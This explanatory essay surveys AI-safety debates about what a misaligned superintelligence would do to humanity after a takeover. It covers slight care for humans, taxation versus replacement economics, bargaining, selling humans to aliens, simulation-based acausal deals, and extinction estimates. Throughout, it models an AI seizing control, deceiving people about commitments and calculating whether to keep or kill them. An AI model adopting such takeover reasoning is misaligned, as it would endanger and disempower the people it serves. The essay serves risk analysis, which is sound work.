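| Steers human development towards its own tastes | People become something they wouldn't have chosen | Permanent disempowerment, or extinction if the change is drastic enough |
| Uploads everyone and leaves them alone | The first to master the new environment rule it until the stars die | Permanent disempowerment, or extinction if everyone would reject being uploaded |

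Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and they conclude that very few kinds of slight care lead to a wonderful future. The list supports that conclusion well, but its support for the claim that everyone dies is much weaker, because people could survive in most of these cases.

A stricter standard is extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more, had thought for longer and were more like the people they wished to be. Soares thought an AI could work this out, but worried that it might instead satisfy one of many other things, such as people's stated preferences, the preferences their behaviour reveals, or ideas they haven't thought through. An AI aiming at any of these could believe it was being kind.

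Even a faithful helper can run into trouble if the beings it helps understand too little. Vincent Conitzer, who works on AI and ethics, imagines humans aligned with ants, meaning that the humans do what the ants would want, by the ants' own concepts, rather than what is good for ants by human standards. In one of his scenarios, the humans concentrate on things ants can conceive of, such as building bridges and defence, and the ants fare badly. People's concepts might be similarly inadequate for guiding a superintelligence. The AI would then have to make some judgments about what is good for people, and its own tastes could influence those judgments.

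### Asking people what they want

Christiano thought Soares was making kindness sound far more delicate than it is. He argued that if ordinary people try to help some creatures and the creatures hate the proposed help, the people try something else. He granted that some utilitarians, without reflection, might "help" humans in a way most humans would consider as bad as murder. But he considered this an unusual feature of utilitarians, since most people would ask first and drop the plan when humans objected.

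Christiano asked Soares to imagine a weaker alien species waiting for humans to arrive. One alien hopes that the humans, who gain nothing by killing them and seem to care a little, will let them live as they like on a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another insists that the humans will have strong opinions about alien society and will transform it in a way as bad as death. Christiano thought the first alien was more likely to be right. He argued that respecting someone's preferences usually includes respecting their independence, and that a helper can avoid killing people without calculating their extrapolated volition.

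Soares replied that he was less worried about help people would refuse than about a series of changes they would accept. People's preferences aren't very consistent, so they might agree to each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Teenagers often hold foolish philosophies, and some would commit to them permanently if they had the power. Another participant answered that a helper worried about this could leave the aliens alone and give them no dangerous power.

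Christiano's argument is stronger on the question of survival. Almost everyone wants to stay alive, and almost any method of finding out what people want would reveal that. An AI needs much less understanding to avoid killing people than to help them grow wiser over thousands of years. But his reply assumes that the AI cares about people's preferences. If it instead cares about some other feature of people, such as how they look or how often they approve of it, it might edit their objections along with their other traits.

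Soares is more convincing about how well the survivors would live. The supplement imagines an AI that shares every human value except the desire for novelty. It might give everyone the best possible day and repeat it for ever. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this, since anyone able to build such an AI could almost certainly have fixed the omission. But the example shows that comfortable irrelevance could be dreadful even if people lived in luxury.

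In 2023, Soares partly shifted towards expecting an AI to keep people and warp them. He thought the case for this plausibly supported a chance of at least one in a thousand. Depending on how much the AI changed them, people would survive without power or would count as dead because so little of them remained. In a 2025 reply to Greenblatt, he similarly wrote that weak preferences about humans would probably get distorted, and that existing people probably wouldn't be what best satisfied those preferences.

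The shift didn't change his main conclusion. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, also from the supplement, he and Yudkowsky call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They treat survival as a niche possibility and compare discussing it to playing philosophical games on the deck of the *Titanic*.

### Boundaries and tolerance

Soares and Christiano mostly discussed what an AI would want for people. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a kind of decency that doesn't require wanting the same things as others. Clippy is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that would turn the whole universe into paperclips. Carlsmith observes that a strict utilitarian with enough power would have much the same problem, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure and the utilitarian would have reason to replace them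 with something more efficient.

Most people aren't like that, and Carlsmith doesn't think this is only because they want nicer things than paperclips. They also give some weight to what others want, simply because others want it. If aliens don't want to die, that is already a reason not to kill them. But he doesn't recommend considering only preferences, since an AI that served everyone's preferences equally would have to serve sadists and consider people who don't exist yet. If it counted possible people equally, it might replace the living with a larger number of people who are easier to satisfy.

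Much of this decency consists of respect for boundaries. Liberal societies let people collect stamps or watch bad television in their own homes, even if their neighbours could have made much better use of the time and money. Carlsmith imagines a group of humans who love making paperclips. They are kind, honest and law-abiding, and cleverer and better organised than everyone else. Without cheating or harming anyone, they gradually become the most powerful group on Earth. They eventually turn most of the universe into paperclips, while everyone else lives as they please in secure "backyards" that are enormous by today's standards.

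Carlsmith would consider that a catastrophic waste of the universe, but a very different wrong from killing people and taking their property. An AI that behaved like the paperclip lovers would leave humanity alive but permanently disempowered, even if it had no interest in human happiness. If it also helped people on their own terms whenever that was easy, as Carlsmith thinks a nice agent should, humanity would end up comfortable but irrelevant.

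Respecting boundaries is simpler than knowing what is good for people, so it avoids most of Soares's difficulties. The AI wouldn't have to decide what a baby really wants, because the baby would have human parents. A participant in the 2023 discussion similarly suggested that the simplest form of pseudokindness is to leave people alone inside a protected region, but noted that they could still destroy themselves, for example by building another dangerous AI.

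Tolerance also has exceptions. Carlsmith agrees that preventing child abuse or genocide can justify crossing a boundary. A reader of Greenblatt's essay imagined a planet of conscious beings whose morality requires them to build an AI that will turn them all into paperclips, including their children, and predicted that many humans would demand violent intervention. An AI with similar scruples might feel obliged to stop something in human society, perhaps factory farming. People would lose some independence, but a limited intervention needn't kill anyone.

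Carlsmith describes what human decency consists of and how humans should treat AIs with different values. He doesn't predict that AIs will have these norms or claim that many kinds of mind would arrive at the same ethic. His essay therefore isn't by itself a reason to think survival is more likely, but it does describe a form of care that could keep people alive even if the AI didn't share their goals.

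For such norms to save anyone, the AI would also have to agree with people about what belongs to them. Carlsmith admits that these lines are hard to draw, and asks whether wild animals have rights to their territory. An AI might decide that the Earth belongs to humans but that sunlight belongs to nobody. It could then enclose the sun and cause every harvest to fail without taking anything it considered human property.

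## Trade, aliens and simulations as reasons to keep humans alive

An AI that cared nothing for people or their property might still keep them alive if it benefited. People might have something to trade with it or some power to hurt it, or someone else might reward it for looking after them.

### Comparative advantage

People often worry that a party which is better at everything has no use for a weaker one. Economists have a standard answer, David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

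| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

In Yudkowsky's example of trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. His arithmetic is correct. Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it needs to make one hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Both countries therefore save time at any price between those two figures, and they trade at two buns per hot dog.

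Yudkowsky accepts the principle but denies that it protects the weaker side, because it implies only that trading is better than not trading, not that it is better than robbery. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, but if it could safely seize Sylvania's fields and save two, it would do better without the Sylvanians. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European conquest of the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the inhabitants' land. A worker can also cost more to keep than the work is worth. A horse could still pull a cart after cars arrived, but if its work was worth less than its hay, its owner might send it to the glue factory.

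Farming uses roughly 6,000 square metres of land per person. A solar farm of that size, yielding 10 watts per square metre, would supply 60 kilowatts, which is 600 times the power a human body runs on. To be worth keeping for their labour, a person would have to be more useful to the AI than any machine it could run on 60 kilowatts. An AI could feed people on much less land, but they would still find it hard to compete with machines.

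After a takeover, people would own only what the AI let them keep, so comparative advantage is less comforting than it would be if their property were secure. With secure property, they could live on rent from their land, however little their labour was worth.

### A ruler that taxes instead of stealing

History has many rulers who could have taken everything from their subjects and didn't. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies economists' explanations of this to a misaligned superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight. It wants to make paperclips, which takes zinc, and humans own the zinc. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, then weakens the humans' position step by step:

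| Situation | What people can do | What the AI does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments can still punish the AI | Punish theft, if that is less costly than putting up with it | Buys the zinc |
| The AI is too strong to punish but has rivals | Move to a rival's territory | Takes only a little, if it is patient |
| One AI rules everywhere | Produce less after a large theft | Taxes them, if it is patient |
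| The AI has only one chance to take anything | Produce only what they need themselves | Pays in advance, if it is patient enough, or ignores them |

The case of a single ruling AI matters most here, because it describes a completed takeover. Suppose the AI can get *S* by taking everything today, after which discouraged humans produce only *s* for it in each later period. If it taxes them moderately instead, it gets *T* in every period. Let *δ* be the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. It prefers taxation if

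*T* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*), or equivalently *δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI taxes people as long as *δ* is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet such a threshold easily, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. The political economist Mancur Olson used the same reasoning to explain why a settled dictator may be better for his subjects than roving bandits. He called the dictator's stake in their output an "encompassing interest".

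The last case is based on the economist Peter Leeson's study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People who expect to lose any surplus can refuse to produce one, which leaves nothing to steal. If the AI wants the goods badly enough, it has to pay for them in advance and collect them once people have made them.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, humans can't escape to a rival, and the AI is short-sighted. This implies that developers who train AIs to care only about the near future, hoping to make them less ambitious, could make a takeover deadlier.

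The model leaves out the option that most worries Yudkowsky, replacing the humans. Suppose machines on the same land would give the AI nothing in the first period, while it built them, and 200 in every later period. Replacing people is then better for the AI than taxing them at 40 whenever *δ* is above one fifth. In the original model, a more patient AI had more reason to spare people, but here it has more reason to get rid of them, because it will accept a temporary loss for a larger permanent gain.

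Thompson's reason for thinking that humans would remain useful is that an AI might have better things to do with its intelligence than mine zinc, such as designing spacecraft, so it would leave the mining to people. But the AI could build simple machines to mine zinc, and it would keep humans only if they did more than the machines with the same land and energy.

The paper also briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, but it's hard to see what they could offer an AI that has no use for anything they make. The model therefore fits the period when an AI still depends on human workers, as Sable does during its pandemic, much better than the centuries after it has robots.

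### Settling instead of fighting

Barnett, now at the AI company Mechanize, expects a misaligned AI to negotiate with people instead of exterminating them, because war is wasteful. Rational parties typically go to war only if they misjudge each other's strength, can't trust each other to keep a deal, or are fighting over something they can't divide. Barnett sees no good reason to expect these problems between humans and AIs.

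Even if he is right, humans might get very little. Suppose an AI has a 99.9% chance of winning a war that would destroy 0.1% of everything at stake. Its expected share from fighting is about 99.8% of the total, so it would reject any deal that gave humans more than about 0.2%. That limit shrinks as the AI becomes more likely to win and the war becomes less destructive.

How much 0.2% is worth depends on what the two sides are dividing. A 0.2% share of the four billion galaxies Nesov considers reachable would be about eight million galaxies, while 0.2% of Earth's land would be an area the size of Italy. At the population density of Bangladesh, eight billion people would need about 4% of Earth's land, not counting farmland. An AI that was impatient, or racing a rival, would care mostly about Earth and might refuse to give up that much land.

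A patient AI would find the same deal easy to accept, since a month's delay would make it lose only about one part in sixty billion of the galaxies. People would therefore have enough bargaining power if they could credibly threaten to delay it by more than a month, perhaps by sabotaging its first factories. This is the best case for Barnett's view, and it doesn't require humans to have any real chance of winning.

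The threat would weaken as the AI's factories and robots spread, and after a completed takeover people might be unable to delay the AI by even a day. Wei Dai warned Barnett that nothing would then stop the AI from breaking the agreement. A device that destroyed valuable equipment if the AI broke the agreement could help, but it would have to work forever against an adversary far cleverer than its builders.

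An AI might solve this by changing its own aims so that it wanted to keep its promise. Thompson points out that kings have limited their own powers so that their subjects would invest. But Soares argued in 2022 that people would have to understand the AI's mind well enough to tell a sincere change from a fake one. An AI that could deceive them would get the benefits of the deal without having to keep it. He thinks anyone able to verify such a promise could probably build an AI that was friendly to begin with.

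Clever opponents may still go to war even though war is wasteful. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes the choice that turns out best in hindsight from the best choice given what each side knows at the time. Suppose an AI could demand 95% of everything and be certain that humans would accept. If it demands 99% instead, there is a 90% chance that humans accept, and otherwise there is a war from which it expects to get 90%. The larger demand gives it 98.1% on average, so the AI takes the risk. One time in ten, this leads to a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid, even though neither made a mistake.

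### Selling humans to aliens

An AI that had no use for people itself might keep them in case somebody else wanted them. As it spread through space, it could meet an alien civilisation willing to trade matter or energy for humans. Even a small chance of such a trade could be reason enough to preserve them. If scanning everyone delayed the AI by a day, it would lose about a hundredth of a galaxy. A one-in-a-thousand chance of trading the scans for 20 galaxies would be worth twice that.

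Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, reasons that the nearest expanding alien civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, because if such civilisations were more common, one would already have taken Earth. Even if two civilisations that far apart started towards each other today at nearly the speed of light, they wouldn't meet for 50 million years. An AI that kept people only to sell them to aliens could either support a living population for all that time or store scans of people as a few kilograms of data, in which case humanity would be extinct until someone ran the scans.

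Greenblatt and another participant in the discussion of his Redwood Research essay disagreed about what the buyers would want. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted to do something to humans that those humans would consider about as bad as death. He thought some buyers would care about what people want and would insist that the AI do nothing to people without their consent. He estimated that living humans would take only slightly more resources than scans, so even a modest premium for living humans could be enough for the AI to keep them alive.

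The other participant expected a much wider range of buyers. Some might want a pristine copy of humanity from the time of the takeover, and be less interested in a population that had spent millions of years in poor conditions. Others might be curious about humans without caring whether they were happy, or might keep them in a pleasant zoo that also served some other purpose. The participant guessed that aliens would treat human wishes more like people treat a tree's wishes than a dog's.

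An AI that didn't know which buyers it would meet would have a strong reason to scan humans rather than keep them alive. It could sell the scans to collectors and zookeepers as well as to kind aliens, and could rebuild the bodies, or even the solar system, if a buyer asked. It would lose only the buyers who insisted that people had lived on without interruption. More kinds of buyer could also raise the price.

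This seems more convincing than Greenblatt's position as long as the AI is selling to strangers in the distant future. A few thousand scans might also tell curious buyers all they wanted to know about humans, and an AI that expected only such buyers would then have no reason to save the other eight billion people. Greenblatt's argument is stronger if kind buyers are common enough for an AI to predict what they want before it kills anybody.

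### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is trade between parties that never communicate. Suppose two AIs are so far apart that no signal can ever pass between them. One wants gold sculptures, the other wants iron ones, and each has plenty of the metal the other would like. If each understands minds well enough to predict what the other will do, each could make some of the sculptures the other wants, provided it predicts that the other is doing the same. Both would then be better off by their own standards, although neither would ever see the sculptures made for it.

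An agent that considers only what its actions cause would see no reason to make this trade, because nothing it does can affect the other AI. The trade requires an agent that sees a connection between its own choice and an accurate prediction of that choice. People disagree about whether rational agents should reason this way, and a new AI might not.

Matolcsi describes how such a trade might save humanity, and explains it mainly in terms of simulations, which are easier to follow:

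1. Somewhere, a civilisation much like ours succeeds in aligning its AI and spreads across a large part of its universe.
2. It uses a small share of its resources to simulate many worlds that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just become able to take over. If computers can't manage this, the civilisation uses real planets with fake stars around them.
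3. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the civilisation watches what it does. The approved behaviour is to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave people otherwise unharmed, and permanently commit itself to letting them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
4. The AI has to make this commitment before it tries to find out whether its world is real, and before it becomes clever enough to tell.
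5. If it does so, the civilisation reveals itself and gives the AI ten real planets. If it doesn't, the best it can hope for is a computer to run on.
6. An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell that it isn't in one of these simulations, so it makes the commitment too. By the time it has spread far enough to be confident that its universe is real, it can no longer harm the people on Earth.

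Let *q* be the probability the AI assigns to being in such a simulation. If it spares people, it gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and loses one if it isn't. It should therefore spare them if 10*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, that is, if *q* is above one in eleven. If there are many simulations for every real takeover, an AI could easily put *q* higher than that.

The reward also specifies how the AI should treat people, which an unknown alien buyer wouldn't do in advance. Matolcsi would give the AI ten planets for leaving humans alone, with a deduction for each person killed in the takeover, and only two if it uploaded everyone or left just a small population alive. The AI could earn up to ten more by improving Earth in ways its inhabitants didn't object to. It would keep the rest of the universe, so even if the plan worked perfectly, humans would be permanently disempowered, though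 perhaps in comfort.

Ten planets wouldn't be nearly enough for an AI that cared about delay, because a month's delay loses it more than fifteen billion stars. If keeping people on Earth slowed it down that much, it would give up the ten planets or settle for the two. Matolcsi accepts this and proposes offering such an AI more than it expects to lose. He thinks enough people would contribute to provide one part in ten million of a successful civilisation's resources.

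### Whether survivors could pay

Soares had argued against several versions of this idea in 2022. One was a plan to ask an AI for half the universe and use that half to run the simulations. An AI that gave away half the universe and got 1% of it back as a reward would have only 51%, so it would do better to keep everything. Matolcsi's plan avoids this problem because the reward comes from civilisations that never lost control.

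Matolcsi's proposal also avoids some of Soares's other objections. Soares thought an AI would recognise the real world, partly because it contains far more computing power than people could put into a simulation. That is a good reason to doubt that any simulation people could run today would fool an AI, but a civilisation with billions of galaxies could make a much more convincing one and could even interfere with the AI's reasoning. Soares also argued that a sound decision-maker would ignore threats, but Matolcsi offers rewards instead. Matolcsi wants even an AI that refuses the deal to be glad that it was created.

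The number of simulations may not matter. In the discussion of Matolcsi's essay, Soares and Greenblatt both argued that an AI that cares about the total number of paperclips would value ten planets in each of a million simulations the same as ten million planets in a single simulation. Only the total number of planets that successful civilisations offer would affect its decision. Matolcsi agreed about such an AI but would still run many simulations, because a new AI might reason less carefully and give more weight to the probability that it is in a simulation.

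Suppose a fraction *p* of civilisations like ours succeed, each pays *K* in total, and each AI that takes over gives up *L* to spare its makers. On average, the AIs gain if

*pK* > (1 − *p*)*L*

If successful civilisations give up one part in ten million of their resources, they can make up for a month's delay as long as about one civilisation in 6,000 succeeds. A year's delay would require about one in 500. So the plan can work even if few civilisations succeed, though not if success is astronomically rare.

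On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split history into branches, and people in branches where humanity succeeded could pay for people in branches where it failed. Soares thinks that the successful branches might have too little to offer. A 20% chance of success doesn't mean that humanity succeeds in 20% of the branches, since the outcome may already be almost fixed and look uncertain only because of our ignorance. Soares calculated that if success would take 75 lucky coin tosses, the survivors couldn't buy even one star for people in the failed branches with everything they had. The chance of 75 heads in a row is about one in 4 × 10²², and the reachable universe has roughly that many stars.

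Matolcsi replied that the outcome can't be that fixed if anyone's work on AI safety matters. Greenblatt illustrated this with a rough calculation about Soares himself, whose birth depended on tiny chance events. If Soares's existence lowers the risk of takeover by even one part in ten billion, then a small change a few decades ago can shift the odds by that much, which is far more than 75 coin tosses would allow. This rules out the most extreme version of Soares's objection, but one in ten billion would still be a very low success rate. At that rate, the survivors would have to spend about a sixth of everything they owned to cover a month's delay.

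Soares agreed that going back several decades makes success much more likely in some branches, because different people would be born. But he argued that survivors in those branches would be only distantly related to us, with less reason to care about our civilisation and an enormous number of other failed ones they could help instead. The plan would then depend on something like insurance, in which many kinds of evolved species that succeed use resources to help those that fail. Greenblatt guessed that evolved life controls about half of all resources, and thought that even a thousandth would probably be enough. Soares expected failures to be correlated, which would make the insurance take a lot of resources.

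Soares had also objected that survivors wouldn't know what the AI wanted. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and there could be far too many possibilities to reward them all. Matolcsi answered that the survivors could sample the kinds of AI that civilisations like theirs produce, and reward each kind about as often as it occurred. After Matolcsi proposed a bet on the dispute, the two discussed it privately, and Soares conceded that part of his argument about sampling was wrong. The survivors could, for example, wait until some species in their own region was about to launch a misaligned AI and use that AI as their sample.

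### Whether survivors would want to pay

Survivors who could make the trade might still prefer to use the resources themselves. Soares guessed that one large flourishing universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, so giving an AI resources in exchange for part of its universe would be a waste. This objection is reasonable when the trade is half a universe for half a universe, but much weaker when survivors could save billions of people by giving up a ten-millionth of what they have. Many people would consider that obviously worthwhile, and they could give from their own share without persuading everyone else.

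Matolcsi was particularly annoyed to hear this objection from someone who warns parents that AI will probably kill their children. He thought that if promising to spend a billionth of humanity's future wealth could lower that risk, people who refuse should admit that the children aren't their main concern.

However, a promise made now may not bind anyone later. One reader compared it to a child's vow to spend all his money as an adult on comic books and action figures. Once the danger had passed, survivors might become strict utilitarians and decide that the planets could support more happiness if used differently. Matolcsi thought that an adult might well keep such a promise if it covered only a hundred-millionth of his money. But after readers warned that acausal trade might expose people to blackmail, he weakened his own commitment, and he now promises to support the plan only if nobody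 finds a serious new reason against it.

Soares eventually granted that some civilisations might pay out of obligation, but he thought the simulations were an unnecessary complication, because aliens could introduce themselves and buy the AI's makers directly instead of fooling the AI and then rewarding it with two stars for giving up one. He therefore treated the proposal as another case of selling humans to aliens, and expected the result to be "weird rather than nice". Matolcsi still saw some use for simulations, since they might influence an AI whose universe contained no friendly aliens.

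### Whether an AI would accept the trade

Other simulators might make competing offers. A reader suggested that an AI that had taken over could simulate its own early days and reward copies of itself that ignored the humans. Matolcsi doubted that such an AI could offer more than humanity. Many people would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, whereas an AI that values all planets equally has no reason to give up ten to get one.

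Some AIs would be hard to reward for sparing humans. An AI might want to do things to people that no decent civilisation would support, or might care only about the humans in its own world. Others might dismiss the argument. Matolcsi imagines one refusing to give up a real planet for a reward from simulators it has never seen. He thinks such an AI probably couldn't take over the world, but admits that many shrewd politicians would react the same way. Greenblatt is more hopeful about trade in general. He said that perhaps 60% of his expectation that an AI would have some motive to spare people came from trade of some kind, and 40% from the AI caring about them, though he wasn't sure.

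The promised reward, like slight care for humans, would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover. Matolcsi points out that an AI wouldn't bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but would still attack the United States if that improved its chance of ruling the universe.

Greenblatt raised the problem that an AI has to decide whether to protect people during the takeover and soon afterwards, when it may still be too unsophisticated to predict what distant civilisations would reward. Those civilisations would know this, so they might not offer a reward that couldn't influence the decision. An AI that recognised its ignorance could scan everyone and work out the decision theory later. Habryka thought that even an AI that accepted the trade might do this, and revive humanity a few years later.

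## How likely each ending is thought to be

In September 2025 Greenblatt combined these considerations, from an AI caring slightly about humans to trade with aliens, into an estimate of how many people an AI takeover would kill. He guessed that on average about half the people alive would die, and that there was about a 25% chance of extinction. For both figures, he assumed that a takeover had happened and counted people as dead if an AI uploaded or drastically altered them against their wishes.

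### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt starts with deaths from industrial expansion. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, because it cares about them or because somebody would reward it for doing so. He puts the chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough at 20%, for example because the AI was impatient or racing a rival. The chance that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, which he rounds to 70%.

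He then cuts the 20% to 15% and raises the chance that people are safe to 72%, because he sees a 30% chance of a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which would probably overcome most obstacles. He raises the chance of safety a little more because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

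Redwood Research's essay gives these figures for the three causes of death:

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Average share killed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| An AI that wants people dead or altered | 8% | 4% | not given |
| The takeover itself | not given | 5% | 25% |
| All three | not given | about 25% | about 50% |

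The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, or 22% if the causes are independent and can overlap. Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die in the other 75% of cases, which adds 26 percentage points to the 25 from extinction. The expected share of people who die is therefore about half.

This average covers outcomes from takeovers that kill almost nobody to takeovers that kill everyone, so it doesn't mean that half of humanity is likely to die.

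### The input that matters most

Greenblatt doesn't explain his 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion. He also gives a 15% chance that the AI has no motive to spare anyone, in which case he expects everyone to die. If that is why the figures match, and if the three causes are independent, it is possible to change one input at a time and recalculate the result. Greenblatt gives no figure for the average share of people that hostile motives would kill, so the table also assumes 7%.

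| Change | Chance of extinction | Average share killed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22% | 51% |
| Hostile motives are twice as deadly | 26% | 55% |
| The takeover itself is twice as deadly | 27% | 67% |
| The chance of any motive to spare people is 50% | 54% | 71% |
| The chance of any motive to spare people is 12.5% | 89% | 93% |

The chance that an AI has a motive to spare people affects the chance of extinction far more than anything else. The last row uses the middle of an estimate by a reader on Redwood Research's site, who found the basic argument reasonable but could give no more than a 10–15% chance that an AI would have even a slight reason to keep people. The reader gave 1% to the AI caring about people, 1% to trade with human civilisations that had survived elsewhere, and 5–10% to aliens. Two people who accept much the same argument can therefore put the chance of extinction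 at 22% and 89% because they disagree about how likely such a motive is.

In later comments, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would care enough to give up more than a ten-billionth of its resources at about 35%, and the chance that trade would give it a reason to do so at about 75%. If these were independent, the chance that the AI had at least one of the two motives would be 84%, close to his original 85%. But he agreed that they are correlated, since both are more likely if kindness comes naturally to many kinds of mind. If they overlapped completely, the figure would be 75%. His estimate for trade also assumes that the AI cares about acausal trade and that nobody offers it more for some other outcome.

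By then he had become more pessimistic. He gave perhaps a 35% chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity, or do something about as bad to them, and perhaps a 25% chance of something "effectively like extinction". If these figures replace his earlier 25% and 15%, the overall chance of extinction rises to about 32%. He attributed much of the change to uncertainty about what counts as extinction.

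Greenblatt had given other figures in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* He first put the chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, and the chance that it would kill everyone at two thirds of that, or about 33%. He later edited the comment to lower the 50% figure to 20%. His estimates of extinction after a takeover have ranged from under 20% to about a third, partly because his definitions changed. In the earlier comments, he didn't count people as killed if the AI preserved their brains and later revived them.

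### Christiano, Soares and Nesov

In 2023 Christiano thought a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that the chance was "more like 50%" than 99%. This measures something different from Greenblatt's 50%. If "billions" means anything from two billion people to all eight billion, a 50% chance of billions of deaths gives an expected death toll of between an eighth and a half of humanity. Christiano didn't say how much of his 50% was extinction.

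He still distinguishes between humanity losing control and people dying. In September 2026, when he joined OpenAI's board, he wrote that he expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies built it without more robust alignment. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes his next sentence: "If that happens then most people could die." Two months later, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. Reading that warning as a forecast of extinction requires the further assumption that a takeover would lead to extinction.

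Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with anything like present methods. Their claim doesn't assume a takeover, though they expect such a superintelligence to lead to one. In the 2023 discussion, Soares said he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans, but if it built an improved imitation of humanity, he would still say that it had killed us. He didn't claim high confidence that people would never get a small future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer.

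Greenblatt would agree about the imitation, but he might count people revived in an alien zoo as survivors, while Soares would say they had died first. Some of the gap between Greenblatt's 25% and Soares's near-certainty therefore comes from how they define survival, but most of it comes from their disagreement about whether the AI would have a motive to keep anyone.

Nesov roughly estimated a 20% chance of extinction, a 2% chance that humanity gets a significant part of the reachable resources, and a 1% chance of a future that warps people in ways they would reject. That leaves 77% for permanent disempowerment, which he expects to be comfortable. His figures are for what happens by default, not for what happens after a takeover, but the difference is small if AIs end up in charge in all but the 2%. His 20% is close to Greenblatt's 25%, although they mean different things by extinction.

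### Nearly nobody or nearly everybody

Levin, who also commented on Greenblatt's essay, thinks a takeover would probably kill either very few people or almost everyone. He compares it to airliner accidents. The great majority kill nobody, but among those with at least one death, roughly half kill everyone on board. Few kill, say, 35% or 50% of passengers, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces forces that about half the passengers can survive.

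He has three other arguments. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, so they would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of beds and drugs, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. Finally, today's AIs often seem to defy people because they have slipped into a delusional or malicious persona, not because they have calculated that defiance would benefit them. A rogue superintelligence might be similar, and might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests. This last argument is a serious objection to Greenblatt's method, which mostly assumes that the AI sensibly weighs human survival against the galaxies it would lose by sparing people.

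Levin's overall forecast has three parts:

- 29% for extinction, or for an AI keeping a tiny fraction of humanity in something like a zoo
- 8% for a superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people
- 63% for it killing less than 1%

None of these figures is conditional on takeover. The 63% includes futures in which people stay in control and nothing terrible happens. Levin says that, given a takeover, his forecast implies that about 89% of people would die. That figure comes out if the first two groups contain all the takeovers and half of humanity dies, on average, in the second:

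(29 + 4) / (29 + 8) = 89%

The calculation does not allow for a takeover that kills hardly anyone, which Nesov thinks is the most likely outcome. If such takeovers accounted for 20 of the 63 percentage points, the expected share killed would fall to 33/57, or 58%.

The comparison with aircraft also has a weakness, because passengers are all in the same crash, while eight billion people live in very different places and conditions. Disasters have often killed an intermediate share of a population. The Black Death, for example, killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans. Greenblatt, answering a reader who feared that an AI would start a nuclear war to take over, guessed that a large exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity. The AI might then stop because it would already have taken over.

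Levin's point about resistance is strongest while people can still do some damage. An AI that already controlled every factory and weapon could move people into shelters before the oceans warmed, and their objections would pose little risk to it. Even if the outcomes do cluster at the two ends, Levin, like Greenblatt, still needs a view about the AI's motives to say which end is more likely.

### Surveys that combine the endings

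Most surveys of larger groups combine extinction and disempowerment in one question, so they rarely show how likely respondents think each ending is. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for AI Impacts. They asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who expected everyone to live comfortably under an AI's rule could give the same answer as one who expected everyone to die.

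Each researcher saw one of three versions:

| What the question asked about | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances causing the outcome | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered each version, but the groups were random and large, which suggests that mentioning loss of control made the outcome easier to imagine. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how these questions were framed. No respondents were asked to assume a takeover, and because the questions combined extinction with disempowerment, we can't tell how many researchers expected survivors.

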